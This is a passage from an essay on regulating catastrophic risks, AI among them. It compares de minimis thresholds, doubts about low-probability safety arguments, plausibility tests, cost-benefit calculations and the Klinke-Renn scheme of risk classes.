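The most direct defence is a "de minimis" rule, which ignores every risk below some fixed probability. The US Food and Drug Administration used this idea to avoid applying a statute that banned all cancer-causing food additives, however slight their effect. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10¹⁹. If all eight billion people alive ate it, the chance that even one of them would get cancer from it would be less than one in a billion. A de minimis rule also requires less knowledge than an expected-value calculation, because officials need to know only whether a risk is above or below the threshold.

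It is harder to say how improbable a harm must be before officials can ignore it. A lifetime risk of one in a million sounds negligible to one person, but across the world's population it amounts to about 8,000 deaths. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues for dropping such thresholds altogether, because they fail at whatever level officials apply them. If each town assesses a chemical separately, every town may find the risk negligible even though someone is almost certain to die. Assessing the whole population over time would avoid this, but nobody can predict all the other chemicals and choices that would affect the total. Officials with limited time still have to ignore some risks, and a rough threshold can be a sensible way to do so when the possible harm is modest, but it is a poor guide when a single event could kill everyone.

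The result can also depend on how somebody describes the risk. In one of Smith's examples, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and the owner ignores any risk below 1 in 15,000. The chance that drilling will release blue asbestos is 1 in 20,000, and so is the chance for brown, so the owner can ignore both. But the chance of releasing either type is 1 in 10,000, which is too high to ignore. An AI developer that listed fifty routes to mass death could dismiss each one in the same way. The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the routes to the same harm before comparing the total with the cut-off.

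Even a cut-off that worked perfectly would exclude few of the disputed AI risks. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction through AI, 0.38%, is 3,800 times one in a million. People who dismiss the danger reject the estimate itself, so a rule for handling small estimates wouldn't resolve that dispute. Phillips-Robins instead proposes guidance that US agencies should not ignore a risk purely because it falls below an arbitrary probability.

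### Why a very low estimate does not settle the matter

A de minimis rule is only as good as the very small numbers that people feed into it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is then:

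P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

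A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Serious flaws also occur in the physical sciences. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

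Particle colliders provide the best-documented case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were more than 1 in 1.5 million, the possibility of error would then add more to the total risk than the analysis's own figure.

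In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were impossible or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a serious gap in a high-stakes safety argument, and that the argument's conclusion can still be true.

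A 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, made a stronger case by giving three arguments against the fear that the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced harmless examples. If that was wrong too, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The review's conclusion could be wrong only if all three arguments failed. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of a flaw, all three would fail only once in a billion cases, but arguments that draw on the same physics are never fully independent.

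Ord and colleagues were still unsatisfied. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flaw was as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that figure was too low to assume without a substantive argument.

This is the weakest step in their case. When a safety argument fails, people are left with their original reason for fearing the disaster, which may be very slight. If the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction would almost vanish. The formula therefore can't replace a judgement of plausibility, because estimating the chance of disaster given a flaw requires one.

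The possibility of error in a safety argument rules out extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the 2008 review, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even with only a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the total probability of disaster could be that low only if the chance of disaster given an error were below 10⁻³¹. Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

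### Mechanisms, experts and tests

A causal mechanism gives people a reason to fear one choice more than another. Some critics feared that the reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe. Holding on to it seems just as likely to lead to disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The same answer is also a reason to dismiss the creature under the seabed and most of what Pascal's mugger says.

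A test that requires a mechanism consistent with known science would count strangelets as a plausible threat, since respectable physicists had proposed that strange matter might be stable. The test would therefore admit some harms that almost certainly won't happen. The philosopher David Resnik accepts this, holding that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost impossible. He judges plausibility by such things as coherence with accepted theory, analogy and precedent.

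Requiring a mechanism can also exclude real dangers. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump, at a time when most medical authorities blamed bad air. Snow had no mechanism they accepted, but he had a map of the deaths, and the parish removed the pump handle. A pattern of harm should therefore count as an alternative to a mechanism. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such pattern, so its mechanism has to be convincing by itself.

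Regulators who cannot judge a mechanism themselves may ask whether some credible experts believe in it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely on the opinion of a qualified minority. Human extinction through AI passes this test because many researchers in the field take it seriously, while the claims of Pascal's mugger fail it. But in 1998 the test would also have admitted the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which a doctor and his co-authors had suggested in *The Lancet*. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. An expert minority can justify a temporary measure while others check its claim, but the measure should lapse if the claim fails.

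Experts can also be too slow to recognise a harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. Such caution makes sense in a laboratory, where a false finding misleads later research, but a regulator who misses a real harm may leave people exposed to a poison. Experts may also have an interest in the outcome, since the people who understand a collider best usually want to run it. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work.

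The strictest test of plausibility is to require a scenario that somebody can simulate or test. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to an AI language model made little difference to the quality of their plans. This result is more informative than a poll of opinions, but it applies only to those teams and to models older than the one that has since matched leading virologists. Arguing from such a result that AI is safe may also be unsound, for example because the teams might have lacked the patience or skill of a real attacker.

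The filters give different answers for the same fears:

| Feared harm | Probability above one in a million | Mechanism consistent with known science | Some credible experts | Can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's magic | No | No | No | No |
| Strangelets from a collider | No, on the physicists' figures | Yes, if strange matter is stable | Yes, as a possibility | Indirectly, through cosmic rays |
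| Cholera from a water pump, 1854 | No figure at the time | No, on the accepted theory | A few | Yes |
| Autism from a vaccine, 1998 | No sound figure | Weak | A few | Yes, and it failed |
| Human extinction through AI | Yes, on most forecasts | Yes, with disputed steps | Yes | Only in part |

Requiring a minimum probability works worst for unfamiliar dangers, because the information needed to estimate their probability is missing. A better condition for taking a feared harm seriously is a mechanism that could cause it or an unexplained pattern of harm. Expert support and test results are more useful for deciding how strongly to respond.

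### Risks that nobody can yet measure

Governments adopted the precautionary principle for dangers that scientists do not yet understand, but the dangers most likely to meet a strict evidence requirement are the ones they understand best. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. Any fear will trigger the principle if the requirement is too weak, but a requirement that is too strong will exclude the uncertain cases the principle was meant for. In 2001, the journalist Michael Pollan similarly complained that conventional risk analysis leaves out whatever analysts cannot quantify and lets the technology go ahead.

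Counting only detectable harm can lead to arbitrary results, as Lundgren and Stefánsson show with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each add half a percentage point to the risk of a fatal disease. The first raises it from almost nothing to 0.5%, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises it from 1% to 1.5%, so statisticians can count the extra deaths but cannot identify the victims. The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, and the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from random variation. A regulator who counted only detectable harm would restrict the first substance and permit the third, though they are equally deadly.

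For AI, the bias would favour risks that resemble past disasters. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. Testers can score a model's answers to virology questions, but they have no comparable test for the gradual loss of a society's ability to correct its mistakes.

Defenders of measurability reply that a risk nobody can measure cannot trigger a defined response. A company might promise to halt development if its model becomes dangerous, but unless it says which test results would count as dangerous, nobody can tell whether it has broken the promise. OpenAI, for instance, sets capability thresholds only for risks that are measurable as well as plausible. Turner and Hartzell add that people who do not know how an activity would cause harm can hardly know which precaution would prevent it.

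This reply is right about thresholds, but many precautions do not need a threshold. Toxicologists rarely know exactly how much more sensitive people are to a chemical than laboratory animals. They take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for humans. The limit is precise and starts from a measured dose, but it allows for a difference in sensitivity that nobody has measured. An AI developer can similarly add safeguards when its tests fail to rule out a danger, without waiting for them to confirm it.

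People can also learn to measure risks that they can't measure now. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let regulators count a drug's harms. If companies and governments attend only to risks they can already measure, they have little reason to develop tests for the others. The economist Alan Randall offers a better rule, that a remedy should require less evidence if it will itself produce evidence. A credible mechanism for the harm would then justify research, incident reporting and a small trial, but a long halt would require more evidence.

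The rule is less helpful when a danger is plausible, nobody knows how to test for it, and developers are moving faster than the research. Findings may then arrive after the systems are in use. A government that wants to slow development in the meantime has to justify the lost benefits without any measurement of the harm it hopes to prevent.

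## The case for cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophes

Some writers think that a government facing a possible catastrophe should still do a cost-benefit analysis. Severity, irreversibility and uncertainty all change the figures, sometimes enormously, but in their view none of these is a reason to stop calculating. Several of these writers conclude that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes.

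### Numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins thinks precaution is unjustified in theory and indeterminate in practice. He begins his theoretical objection by arguing that policymakers always have some information about probabilities, so a rule for deciding without them would never apply. Defenders of precaution often answer that it should apply only above some threshold of plausibility. He replies that a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Officials can set those two thresholds sensibly only by comparing probabilities and damage, and once they are doing that, they might as well complete the cost-benefit analysis.

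This proves less than he thinks, because a regulator can ask whether a feared harm has a credible mechanism without naming a probability, and many safety officials do. It is harder to answer the practical complaint that being told to take precautions doesn't help an official choose among them or decide how much to spend. An official who fears a pandemic could fund vaccines, stockpile masks, tighten laboratory rules or restrict AI models that answer questions about virology, but her budget won't cover everything and some of the options may conflict.

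Phillips-Robins proposes amending Circular A-4, the White House's guide to how federal agencies should analyse regulations, so that agencies quantify extreme risks as far as they can and then defend the result with a full qualitative case. He also wants an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, with experts' estimates and proposals for reducing them. He argues that having to give reasons makes officials think harder and exposes their choices to Congress and the public.

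The written case also guards against what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate every decision. In one thought experiment, Pascal gives a mugger his wallet in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. But simply refusing to act on expected value is also hard to justify, because a series of trades that each seem like an improvement can end in a minuscule chance of success. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one, and the same trade can be repeated, each time with slightly worse odds of saving far more lives.

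Phillips-Robins's solution is to distrust very large estimates of a policy's benefits. In some statistical models, this distrust grows so quickly that a policy's expected value falls as its claimed benefits rise. Asking for a plausible explanation alongside the figures is a reasonable check, but it also lets officials who dislike a result justify ignoring it.

### A sum for the United States

Shulman and Thornley do the kind of analysis that Phillips-Robins recommends in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average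 American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list things the US government could do about it, including developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, strengthening arms control and funding AI safety research. Their estimates for the separate items come to about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Their sum runs as follows:

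| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
| Cut in each American's chance of dying | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
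| Cost | $400 billion |

Most of these choices make the spending harder to justify. Seven million dollars was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% was the highest discount rate that US agencies had to use. (Discounting reduces the value of benefits that arrive later, here by almost half.) Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays everything at the start and receives all the benefit at the end, and they leave out foreigners and every disaster that kills fewer than five billion people. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

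The result is much more sensitive to the risk reduction assumed in the first line of the table. If the programme cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would be worth $323 billion and would fail the cost-benefit test. The break-even point is about 0.062 percentage points. Nobody has data that could settle the true figure. To defend theirs, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match ours on the available evidence, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think that 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. But 0.5 is more than a quarter of all the risk they attribute to the decade, which is a lot to expect from wastewater monitoring and treaties.

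The cost-benefit case is firmer for pandemics because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the expected cost of the pandemic measures.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. With the other inputs unchanged, that money would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Many people who doubt that AI will kill anyone could accept that figure. It supports funding research, but it doesn't show that halting AI development would be worth the cost, which would be vastly more than $10 billion.

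The economist Charles Jones supports spending on a larger scale. If people value their lives at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's economic output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, at least 1% is justified, again with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year. Jones isn't especially pessimistic about AI, but Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that even a 1% probability of disaster would warrant "economically large" action.

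The same methods can also endorse taking a large risk of extinction. In earlier work, Jones considered an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-off chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, a common assumption in economics, society should accept a risk of up to about one in three. The acceptable risk is far smaller if extra income loses its value faster as people grow rich. Anyone who would apply cost-benefit analysis to extinction has to explain why the second assumption is better than the first, which also has respectable defenders.

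### The risks of precaution itself

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong form is paralysing. Every option open to a government, including leaving things as they are, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against taking such risks forbids every option, even the precaution itself. He argues that people fail to notice this partly because they feel a loss more keenly than a benefit that never arrives. For example, a patient poisoned by a new drug knows what happened, but one who dies because the drug came two years late usually doesn't know that an earlier release would have helped.

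AI makes the forgone benefits unusually large. Suppose a system would speed up medical research enough to save 50,000 lives a year, so that delaying it for a year would result in 50,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 160,000 chance of human extinction has the same expected death toll. A government concerned only with people alive today should therefore delay the system if doing so would lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. If the system would save five million lives a year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 1 in 1,600. Sunstein's objection defeats arguments for delay that count only the deaths AI might cause, but it does not show that delay is a mistake in either case.

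One reply is to limit precaution to the very worst harms. If only extinction counts, the government must clearly delay, but it must also completely ignore the 50,000 patients and the five million. Under this rule, the paralysis also returns whenever both options could end in extinction.

Daniel Steel gives a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, which involves two conditions. Consistency means that the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that, among the measures that meet this condition, the government should prefer those with lower costs and fewer side effects. If screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce a biological threat as much as banning AI models from discussing biology, the government should screen the orders.

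These conditions remove the contradiction without turning precaution into cost-benefit analysis. Steel's efficiency condition compares precautions with each other but doesn't test whether the cheapest adequate one is worth its cost. A government could therefore satisfy it and still spend a trillion dollars guarding against a remote danger. Sunstein would consider this a serious omission. Steel would reply that governments often can't calculate the benefits well enough to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost.

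The European Commission came closer to the critics in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), which still shapes how EU institutions use the idea. It called for precautionary measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, to treat similar cases alike, and to be consistent with measures already taken in comparable areas. Authorities should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible, and review the measures as the science develops. Consistency in this sense, which differs from Steel's, would require a government that tolerates a certain level of risk from chemical plants to explain why it demands more of an AI company whose product poses a similar risk.

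The Commission did not make economic analysis decisive, and it held that protecting public health may take priority over economic considerations. But much of the debate over precaution and cost-benefit analysis concerns versions of precaution that the EU's guidance rejects.

### When expected losses have no limit

The most technical challenge to cost-benefit analysis came from the economist Martin Weitzman. In 2009, writing about climate change, he published what he called a "dismal theorem", which showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. Phillips-Robins explains the difficulty with an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 90% chance of causing between two and five degrees of warming. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the distribution has thin tails, there is little chance of more than about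 six degrees, but if it has fat tails, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1%. Scientists don't know which distribution is right, and the damage at ten degrees would be far greater.

A simplified example shows how a sum like this can become infinite. Economists generally assume that losing income hurts people more the less they have. If welfare equals −1 divided by consumption, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the last. The example compares two distributions, both with a 1% chance of a disaster that halves consumption at least once.

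In the thin-tailed case, each additional halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. Probabilities shrink faster than losses grow, and the expected loss is 0.02 times the harm done by a single halving. In the fat-tailed case, each additional halving is half as likely as the one before. The loss doubles each time the probability halves, so each additional halving adds almost the same amount to the expected loss, which grows without limit.

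Weitzman also argued that ignorance alone can fatten the tails. Even if temperatures followed a thin-tailed distribution, scientists with limited data could not be sure how spread out it was. Averaging over all the possibilities, including very wide ones, can produce a fat-tailed distribution. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid the danger. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but he saw the result as supporting a general form of precaution wherever the possible losses have no limit.

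William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied in a 2011 paper that the theorem depends on special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, as in the second case above but not the first. Welfare must also fall without limit as consumption approaches zero; if it has a floor, the expected loss is finite. The second assumption would commit society to paying almost anything to remove the smallest chance of losing all consumption, from an asteroid for example, and no society behaves like that. People drive to work and board aeroplanes, so they evidently don't regard even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

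Nordhaus is right that welfare has a lower limit. Phillips-Robins agrees, but points out that the answer then depends heavily on where analysts set that limit. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is about 0.04 if they leave out everything worse than five halvings of income, and 0.09 if they leave out everything worse than ten. The second figure is more than double the first, even though ten halvings would leave people with about a thousandth of today's income, on which hardly anyone could survive. Economists can still calculate an expected loss despite the theorem, but the result may depend on the part of the distribution for which they have the least evidence.

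Shulman and Thornley do not arrive at an infinite loss because they price each death and the number of Americans is finite. At $7 million each, the deaths of all 330 million would be a loss of about $2,300 trillion. That covers less than a twentieth of humanity, yet it is nearly four times the $600 trillion that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction.

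### Weighing false alarms against misses

A regulator who faces a possibly dangerous technology can make two mistakes. It can restrict something harmless, which is a false alarm, or permit something harmful, which is a miss. Let *p* be the probability of harm. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and permitting has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Restricting is therefore cheaper when:

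*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If wrongly delaying an AI system costs $10 billion and wrongly releasing it costs $990 billion, the regulator should delay it when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If wrongly releasing it would cost only $90 billion, the threshold is 10%. The 9.5% threshold in the earlier choice between proceeding and pausing comes from the same formula, with a cost of 100 for wrongly pausing and 950 for wrongly proceeding.

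Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, builds a fuller model that also includes the quality of the evidence. The model is borrowed from signal detection theory, which studies how to separate a real signal from noise. The regulator intervenes only if the evidence is strong enough, and that threshold depends on the costs of the two errors and on how likely harm seemed beforehand.

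Suppose a test gives a warning for 60% of harmful systems and 10% of harmless ones, and the regulator's threshold is 1%.

| Chance of harm before the test | After a warning | After no warning | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.04% | Permit whatever the result |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | Wait for the result |
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% | Restrict whatever the result |

In the bottom row, the regulator is still uncertain but has no reason to wait, because neither result could change its decision. Kaivanto interprets the Rio Declaration's version of precaution in much the same way. The top row corresponds to what European industry groups call the innovation principle, under which lawmakers would assess how every proposal affects innovation. He argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms. They apply at opposite ends of the same calculation, and the regulator should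 wait and monitor in the range between them.

The model can also account for Sunstein's worry. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes. Some of these proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Such side effects make a false alarm more harmful and reduce the benefit of a justified restriction, so the probability needed to justify action rises. A regulator that counted them might still have acted to protect the ozone layer, but it would have had to compare the phase-out with particular alternatives.

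Kaivanto's model also gives an explanation of why people disagree sharply about AI. If the public stops believing that scientists can tell harmful systems from harmless ones, test results no longer change anyone's mind. Each group then acts on its own view of whether it would be worse to allow a harmful system or restrict a harmless one, so one group wants to remove every restriction and the other wants to shut the industry down. Both may be reasoning correctly from their assumptions about how much harm each mistake would do.

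Kaivanto restricts his model to cases where a regulator knows roughly how large a loss each error would cause, which requires knowing what people will use the system for. A regulator can learn this about an AI tool that reads medical scans by testing it in a "regulatory sandbox", a time-limited, supervised trial with relaxed rules. Kaivanto thinks this is not feasible for general-purpose models, because their uses and misuses are open-ended. These models are behind most of the extreme risks, and for them the formula is more useful for locating the disagreement than for setting thresholds.

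### Critics of precaution for AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued in 2019 that speculative worries about AI should not hold back its concrete benefits, and that policymakers should reject the precautionary principle outright. Kaivanto calls this the mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution. He has a point, because a presumption that every technology may proceed until someone makes a compelling case against it settles the matter in advance, just as a presumption against all new technology does. Neither presumption requires anyone to compare the harm of wrongly allowing a technology with the harm of wrongly blocking it.

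The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a more specific criticism. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that the risk-management rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act grew out of precaution and suit an older kind of AI, which analysed large data sets for a known purpose. The rules don't fit large language models well, so AEI prefers to regulate particular applications case by case. That seems sensible for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it would do much less about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because no company would apply for permission to sell that application.

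Other sceptics of regulation want governments to prepare. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, opposes burdensome rules but calls the status quo insufficient because a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise. In 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, even some relatively laissez-faire people in the federal government and think tanks then began to consider requiring approval before the most advanced models are released. People can change their minds without giving up cost-benefit analysis, because evidence that a harm is more likely or more severe changes the calculation.

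In October 2025, RAND published Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a full cost-benefit treatment of AI disasters from industrial accidents to extinction. According to the summary on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, it examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This is again break-even analysis, with the probability as the unknown.

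A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a $50 billion disaster must lower the yearly chance of that disaster by two percentage points to break even. If the disaster would kill 350,000 Americans, a loss of about $5 trillion at the current official value of a life, lowering the yearly chance by 1 in 5,000 is enough. A sceptic and a pessimist who disagree about the true risk might both accept that the safeguard is worth its cost in the second case.

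Jackson and Frelinger also developed scenarios for smaller incidents by analogy with cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects incidents of this size to happen regularly. He recommends judging AI by its benefits minus the damage it causes, and suggests that a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake one that adopted it earlier. Ordinary risk management suits incidents of this size, but their number is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

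### Where the two approaches part

The error-cost formula can show when cost-benefit analysis and precaution lead to different decisions. Two hypothetical measures illustrate this, using Posner's $600 trillion as the cost of extinction. A three-month delay for safety tests would cost $12 billion if AI is harmless and would prevent 1% of the extinctions that would otherwise occur. A permanent ban would cost $12 trillion and prevent all of them. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above about 0.2%, and the ban if it is above about 2%.

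On these figures, both the superforecasters (median estimate of extinction through AI: 0.38%) and the experts on AI risk (3%) should support the delay, but only the experts should support the ban. Most advocates of precaution would support the delay too. For measures that impose little burden relative to the danger, such as testing, incident reporting and reversible release, the choice between cost-benefit analysis and precaution seldom matters.

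It matters a great deal for expensive ones. If the ban would cost $60 trillion, the threshold rises to about 9%, above both medians. Someone who accepts the ruin argument would impose the ban anyway, as long as the threat was genuine. A defender of cost-benefit analysis would refuse, arguing that losing $60 trillion of income, medicine and safety would also cause a great many deaths. But that refusal depends on using Posner's figure. With Shulman and Thornley's figure of $2,300 trillion for American lives alone, the threshold falls to about 2.5%, and the experts' median exceeds it again. Analysts can therefore reverse the verdict on a ban by changing the dollar value they place on a life, without any new evidence about AI.

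Cost-benefit analysis sometimes requires more action than precaution does. The weak form of precaution lets a government cite other priorities as a reason not to act, whereas Shulman and Thornley's calculation implies that it should spend the $400 billion. The calculation applies equally to risks that nobody created, such as natural pandemics, where no developer can bear a burden of proof.

The approaches also differ over what happens when nobody has a usable estimate. Under cost-benefit analysis, a regulator that wants to restrict a model has to produce a better estimate than the company's, usually with less information. If the burden of proof is on the developer, a poor estimate counts against release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour stating in advance how much risk is acceptable, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. American aviation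 rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. But they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and they warn that a fixed limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

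## How regulators sort risks

Risks are often high in some of severity, irreversibility, uncertainty and plausibility, but low in others. The failure of a large dam could kill thousands of people, but engineers understand dams well. A new chemical may turn out to be harmless, but nobody could remove it from the sea. To decide which of these risks deserves precaution, a regulator needs a rule for combining the criteria. Scientific advisers in Germany, the EU's chemicals legislators and the drafters of the EU's code of practice for AI have each developed a different rule.

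### Nine criteria and six classes

Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn set out the most detailed scheme for sorting risks in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). They developed it from a 1998 report on global environmental risks by the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists that advises the federal government.

They begin by setting aside the easy cases. If a possible harm is modest, well understood and reversible, routine management is enough. If it is both enormous and likely, the risk is intolerable and the government should ban or reduce it. For everything in between, assessors consider nine criteria:

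| Criterion | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | How many deaths, injuries or other losses would there be? |
| Probability | How likely is the damage? |
| Incertitude | How unsure are the answers to those two questions? |
| Ubiquity | How far would the damage spread geographically? |
| Persistency | How long would it last? |
| Reversibility | Could people restore the earlier state? |
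| Delay effect | How much time passes between the cause and the damage? |
| Violation of equity | Do some people bear the risk while others enjoy the benefits? |
| Potential of mobilisation | How much conflict and alarm does the risk provoke? |

Public alarm is the entry most open to dispute, because how much a technology frightens people may not match how dangerous it is. Klinke and Renn include it, but as the next table shows, alarm alone leads to public discussion, not restrictions.

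Rating each criterion only as low, medium or high would still produce 19,683 possible combinations. Klinke and Renn reduce these to six classes according to the criteria on which a risk is extreme, and name the classes after figures from Greek mythology. One is named after Damocles, who sat beneath a sword hung by a single hair. Another, named after the one-eyed Cyclops, covers risks for which assessors can tell how bad a disaster would be but not how likely it is.

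| Class | What sets it apart | Examples | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very large damage and very low probability, both fairly well known | Nuclear power, large dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large damage, fairly well known, but unknown probability | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both unknown, and damage possibly large | Release of genetically modified plants | Precaution-based |
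| Pandora | Signs of widespread, lasting and irreversible damage, but incomplete evidence | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution-based |
| Cassandra | Large and probable damage after a long delay | Gradual climate change | Discourse-based |
| Medusa | Small risk according to experts, but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discourse-based |

Risk-based management means making a disaster smaller or less likely, improving the estimates and preparing for emergencies. Precaution-based management means containing the activity so that a mistake stays small, looking for substitutes and paying for research. Discourse-based management covers two classes of risk. For a Cassandra risk, the government tries to make people care about a distant harm that scientists already expect. For a Medusa risk, it tries to build trust by involving the public in the decision.

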